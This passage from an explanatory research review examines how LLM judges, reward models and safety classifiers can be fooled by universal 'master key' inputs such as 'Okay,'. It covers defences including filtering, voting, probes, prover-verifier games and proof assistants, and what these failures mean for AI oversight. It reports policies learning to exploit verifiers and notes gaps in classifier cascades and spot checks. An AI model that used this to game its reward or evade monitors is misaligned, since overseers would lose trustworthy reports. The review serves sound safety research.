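These rewrites test two known biases. Lu and colleagues did not search for responses that score highly on every prompt, so it is unclear whether their method lowers the score of the best universal input.

### Cleaning the input

Developers can also remove suspicious text before it reaches the verifier, without changing the verifier itself. For Li and colleagues' strings, the benefit depends on the judge. The strict filter, which excluded every string with a special marker, a chat role or a verdict, made Omni-Judge nearly immune but barely helped Qwen3-30B. In a separate test on Qwen3-30B, Li and colleagues kept the strings but deleted special markers and standardised the spaces, and coverage went from 96% to 97%.

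Qwen3-30B accepts ordinary words such as "Okay", which no filter could block without also blocking real answers. Even the strict filter might reject too many correct solutions to be practical, since they often contain the word "answer". The experiment counted the bad strings the filter stopped, but not the good solutions it would reject. Deleting special markers is easy and does little harm, so it makes sense for judges like Omni-Judge, but it can't replace training.

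Biometric systems have a similar initial defence, liveness detection, which checks whether a face or finger belongs to a living person. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar note that it protects only the sensor. If an attacker can bypass the sensor and submit data directly, only the verifier's own acceptance region limits which inputs pass.

### Reasoning and voting

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of several verdicts had mixed results as a safeguard. Across all five question sets, the average acceptance rate of the ten master keys rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. The worst-case rate rose for both judges, from 31.0% to 91.3% for the 7B model and from 90.9% to 97.0% for the 72B model.

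The larger judge's average fell to 5.3% on the multi-subject questions but rose on school arithmetic, so a developer who tested only one set would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

Voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong about an input. If a judge accepts a string with probability p each time, independently, the probability that at least three of five verdicts accept it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

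Voting lowers a p of 30% to about 16% but raises a p of 70% to about 84%, so it makes occasional mistakes rarer and common ones more common. Because Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting at the same time, their results don't show how much each contributed. The combination also requires five written explanations per answer instead of a single word.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more in mathematics and requires no extra computation. Cautious ensembles can also help reward models, as long as the ensemble members don't share a flaw.

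### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier reads a request to a chatbot, or the whole exchange, and blocks it if it seems harmful. Some people deliberately look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get harmful answers to many different questions. These are the equivalent of master keys for a judge.

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers against such jailbreaks in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor designed to need less computation. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one examines only those that look suspicious. As a hypothetical example, if the larger classifier uses ten units of computation per exchange, the smaller one uses one, and 5% of exchanges go on to the larger one, the average is 1.5 units instead of ten. But harmful exchanges that the smaller classifier misses never reach the larger one.

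The study also tested linear probes as a way to detect harmful exchanges with less computation. A probe applies a simple formula to the chatbot's own internal activations, so it needs no second model to read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers fine-tuned from language models. The thresholds in this comparison allowed each system to wrongly refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

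Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Adding a probe that reads the chatbot's activations may therefore vary the errors more than adding another model that reads the same text. But the 7,000 exchanges were a fixed collection, so they don't show how well the combination would resist testers who adapt their attempts to it.

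## What does this mean for oversight that relies on verifiers?

Many plans for supervising advanced AI assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. If so, a small model or a busy person can oversee a model that is much better at the task. Zhao and colleagues trace this assumption to a 2018 research agenda by Leike and others, and it is a common reason for using LLMs to grade other models' work. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a model that learns to write long legal contracts. Paying a person to read a whole contract carefully for each training label would be far too expensive, so developers need a cheaper check that is still reliable.

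### What a sound check looks like

Some tasks have reliable checks that take little computation. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the result as C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check, one of the examples in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), takes at most about three million. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree.

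If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. Changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 adds column j of D to Dr, so Dr cannot be zero both before and after the change. At least half of the choices of r therefore reveal the error. A wrong C passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent checks with probability at most about one in a million. This bound holds even if an adversary who knows the method designed C, as long as the checker picks r after receiving C.

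Complexity theorists call this property soundness. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that nobody has to trust, then accepts or rejects its claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define two requirements for a verifier V, where x is a question and y an answer:

- completeness: there is a prover that V always accepts when y is the correct answer to x;
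- soundness: for every prover, every x and every wrong y, V accepts with a probability of at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. The requirement covers every wrong answer and every argument for it, so testing a sample of wrong answers cannot establish that the requirement is met.

### What one universal input does to soundness

For an LLM judge, s is the highest probability that V(t, w) = 1 over all questions t and all responses w that are wrong for t. If w is wrong for every question, then

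AR(w) ≤ s.

Qwen3-30B accepted at most 2% of ordinary wrong answers but accepted "Okay" followed by a comma for 85% of the MATH problems, so its soundness error is at least 0.85. The verdict in that test depended only on which of two scores was higher, so if the judge accepted a string for a problem once, it would accept it every time, and s is 1. Reducing the acceptance rate for ordinary wrong answers from 2% to 0.002% would not change this as long as the string still passed.

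A learned verifier can fail this standard even without a universal input, because a single wrong answer that it always accepts for one question makes s equal to 1. A slightly flawed verifier can therefore have the same soundness error as a useless one. The wolf attack probability is more informative here because it measures how often a prover can succeed without any skill. A prover with a universal input doesn't have to read the question or search for a flaw specific to it.

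Repetition also helps less with a judge than with Freivalds' check. Each repeat of Freivalds' check draws a new r, which gives a wrong matrix another chance to fail, while asking a judge again about the same comma mostly produces the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a model as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover might use. Nobody has shown such a bound for the LLM judges that accept master keys.

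If judging is easier than producing, that shows at most that a good verifier exists for the task. Developers still need a way to obtain that verifier, but ordinary training minimises average error.

### Training a verifier against a prover

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to train verifiers to be sound. In their game, one network (the verifier) earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more powerful network (the prover) earns a reward whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no, so the verifier sees misleading messages throughout training.

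The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits before the question arrives and the prover then responds as well as it can, the game's equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy, are exactly the protocols that are complete and sound. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier can adapt to anything else.

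In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 pixel picture, but could see only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. (Anil and colleagues call these figures precision in some places and specificity in others, but only specificity fits the reported recall of 100%.) They acknowledge that the robust verifier might still accept false proofs that their search did not find.

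Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that unless the players' strategies are restricted, a game can reach an equilibrium with an unsound verifier. They restored the match between equilibria and sound protocols by letting the players exchange several messages and by replacing average error with worst-case error in both players' objectives.

Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training in their experiments because worst-case error is hard to minimise in practice. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The two models discussed short Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, and the verifier had to decide whether each program met its specification. The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier was wrong every time.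 Most protocols reduced that number, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the particular provers that training produced. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods, in their current form, don't guarantee safety.

### A weaker promise for language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately relaxed the requirement. Their verifier has to resist only provers from the same model family as the one it oversees, and in experiments only those with limited training. Any guarantee therefore applies only if the developer knows which models will submit answers.

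They used school arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained a small verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers. They then trained a large prover to play two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They trained the next verifier from scratch on both the earlier solutions and the new ones.

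To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of the three found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4. Much smaller verifiers made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say poor settings might explain both failures. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. These results support oversight by weaker models up to a point, since a moderate gap in size worked better than a very large gap or none.

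Helpful solutions also became easier for people to check. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately in later rounds. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

### A verifier that someone has proved sound

Amit and colleagues kept the strict definition but did not train the verifier. A person writes it and proves that its soundness error, s, is small, and only the prover learns. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18, the model outputs 6 as its answer and the numbers −1 and 1 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 12 and 18 and that (−1) × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. A wrong answer fails at least one check, whatever proof comes with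 it, so s is 0.

This guarantee applies to individual answers. If a model is right 99% of the time, a user still can't tell whether a particular answer is among the 1% that are wrong. With a sound verifier, an accepted answer is almost certainly right, even if the model is bad or hostile.

The model's rate of producing valid proofs is still an average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee a proof for any given input. A small transformer gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs when it didn't have to prove its answers. After training on accepted proofs, it proved its answer for 60.3% of pairs, and when the training data also showed intermediate steps, it did so for 96.0%. That last version was right on 98.6% of pairs, so for 2.6% it had the right answer but no valid proof. Amit and colleagues' method also currently needs a separate model for each skill, and someone has to write a verifier for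 each one, which no one knows how to do for a skill like writing a good legal contract.

### Rules instead of models

For many mathematical questions, developers can replace the judge with a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Zhao and colleagues report that the rule-based program math-verify judged 66.95% of answers correctly on VerifyBench, compared with 95.7% for o1 and 95.15% for Master-RM-32B. On the harder version, the figures were 76.0%, 88.8% and 86.8%. Part of the gap arises because the test includes multiple-choice and text answers as well as numbers and formulas.

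The program's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on mathematical answers from a strong open model. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one difficult collection and under 60% on general science questions. They can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise warns that math-verify can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

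In training, wrongly accepting a string can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting an answer. A wrong rejection only loses a reward, but the policy can learn to write nothing except the accepted string. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of wrong rejections by adding a small language model that reconsiders the answers the rules reject. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests with this hybrid and 55.0% with rules alone, and the gap on science questions was 3.6 points. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong model-based verifier matters more when the answers are harder to verify.

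This kind of hybrid verifier accepts any answer that either its rules or its model accepts. The rules should reject a lone colon because it contains no answer to extract, but the colon then goes to the model, which may accept it. Adding the model therefore recovers correct answers but also lets through every universal input that fools the model. Huang and colleagues replaced the small model with a version fine-tuned for marking. The new version recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed in static tests, up from 49%, but the policy's score fell to 55.6%. They report that policies exploited fine-tuned verifiers especially easily, although one that gives its verdict without written reasoning showed no sign of exploitation when it supplied the rewards.

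Hand-written rules can also be unsound, as the universal wolf for the finger-vein matcher shows. The divisor check is trustworthy because there is a proof that no wrong answer can pass it, and few answer-checking programs have such a proof.

### Proof assistants and the statement problem

Proof assistants such as Lean come closest to a general sound verifier. A user states a theorem in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Unless the program's core has a bug, no universal input can make it accept false theorems, regardless of how that input was found.

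A proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof exactly, but it cannot check whether the formal theorem matches the claim its author meant. Zhang and colleagues make this point about a system that turns ordinary proofs into formal ones. Suppose someone translating a claim about whole numbers mistakenly assumes that n is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such n exists, so any conclusion about n follows, and one short proof of the contradiction works for all of them. That proof is a kind of universal input, made possible by an error in the translation, which Lean does not check.

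People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but if developers give the job to an LLM judge, the system is again only as reliable as that judge. Many tasks, such as judging whether a contract protects a client, can't currently be stated formally.

### Does robustness have to come first?

Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go experiments, and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI argue that oversight by learned models will stay fragile until researchers solve the problem of robustness. Even without an attacker, training a policy on a verifier's rewards is in effect a search for the verifier's weaknesses.

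Past repairs give this view some support, since new attacks still worked against retrained image classifiers and defended Go programs. Hardening worked much better on the judge Qwen3-30B, but similar training made some versions of Omni-Judge more vulnerable.

Kirchner and colleagues argue the opposite, that a verifier need only withstand "the class of models we solicit answers from". A judge in a training run scores only what one policy writes, whereas a face matcher has to resist anything an attacker can put in front of a camera. Omni-Judge partly supports this view, because the small policy trained against it never wrote the strings that fool it.

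General-Verifier resisted those fixed strings but not the policies trained against it, so resistance to fixed strings doesn't guarantee resistance to trained policies. A policy changes as it learns, and a verifier has to withstand every policy that training might produce. More training widens that range, so a verifier that resists 8,000 steps of attack may not resist 80,000.

Retraining and spot checks are meant to catch wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Suppose a trusted checker examines a random sample of the accepted answers. If a policy has learned a master key and half of its accepted answers are wrong, five checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, it takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Spot checks can therefore easily miss a universal input unless the policy uses it often.

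Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about when a few checks are enough. They call a long computation based on many human judgements robust if changing up to a small share ε of them never changes the result. To change the result, a dishonest prover must then falsify more than that share, so the number of judgements the verifier needs to check grows only with 1/ε. If ε is 10%, 29 random checks find a false judgement with at least 95% probability, whether there are 1,000 judgements or a million. The full protocol also has to confirm that the prover used the judgements correctly. If the result depends on every judgement, a few checks are not enough. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question. Their method uses a single prover, while debate, the better-known alternative, has two models argue for opposing answers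 and assumes that they are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

Whether robustness has to come first depends on how many wrong acceptances it takes to do harm. A training run can still succeed despite some false rewards, and developers can stop it, repair the judge and start again, so Kirchner and colleagues' condition is reasonable there. A phone lock or a filter against weapons instructions may fail completely the first time it accepts the wrong input, when retraining it would be too late to help, so Gleave's position is stronger for such uses.

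Spot checks also need a checker that is better than the verifier, and people are not always better. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, adding checks gives a true claim more chances to fail. If a person handles each check of a true claim correctly 98% of the time, independently, the claim passes all 29 checks only 56% of the time. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, contractors judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, as the flaws became subtler. That comparison comes from a pilot study with design problems, but it suggests that answers that fool a well-trained small verifier also tend to fool people in a hurry.

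Retraining is similarly limited because it needs reliable labels. Kirchner and colleagues could label wrong solutions for the verifier because the arithmetic problems had known answers. When nobody can reliably grade a model's work, developers don't have such labels, so they depend on another verifier both to retrain the first one and to test whether the retraining worked.
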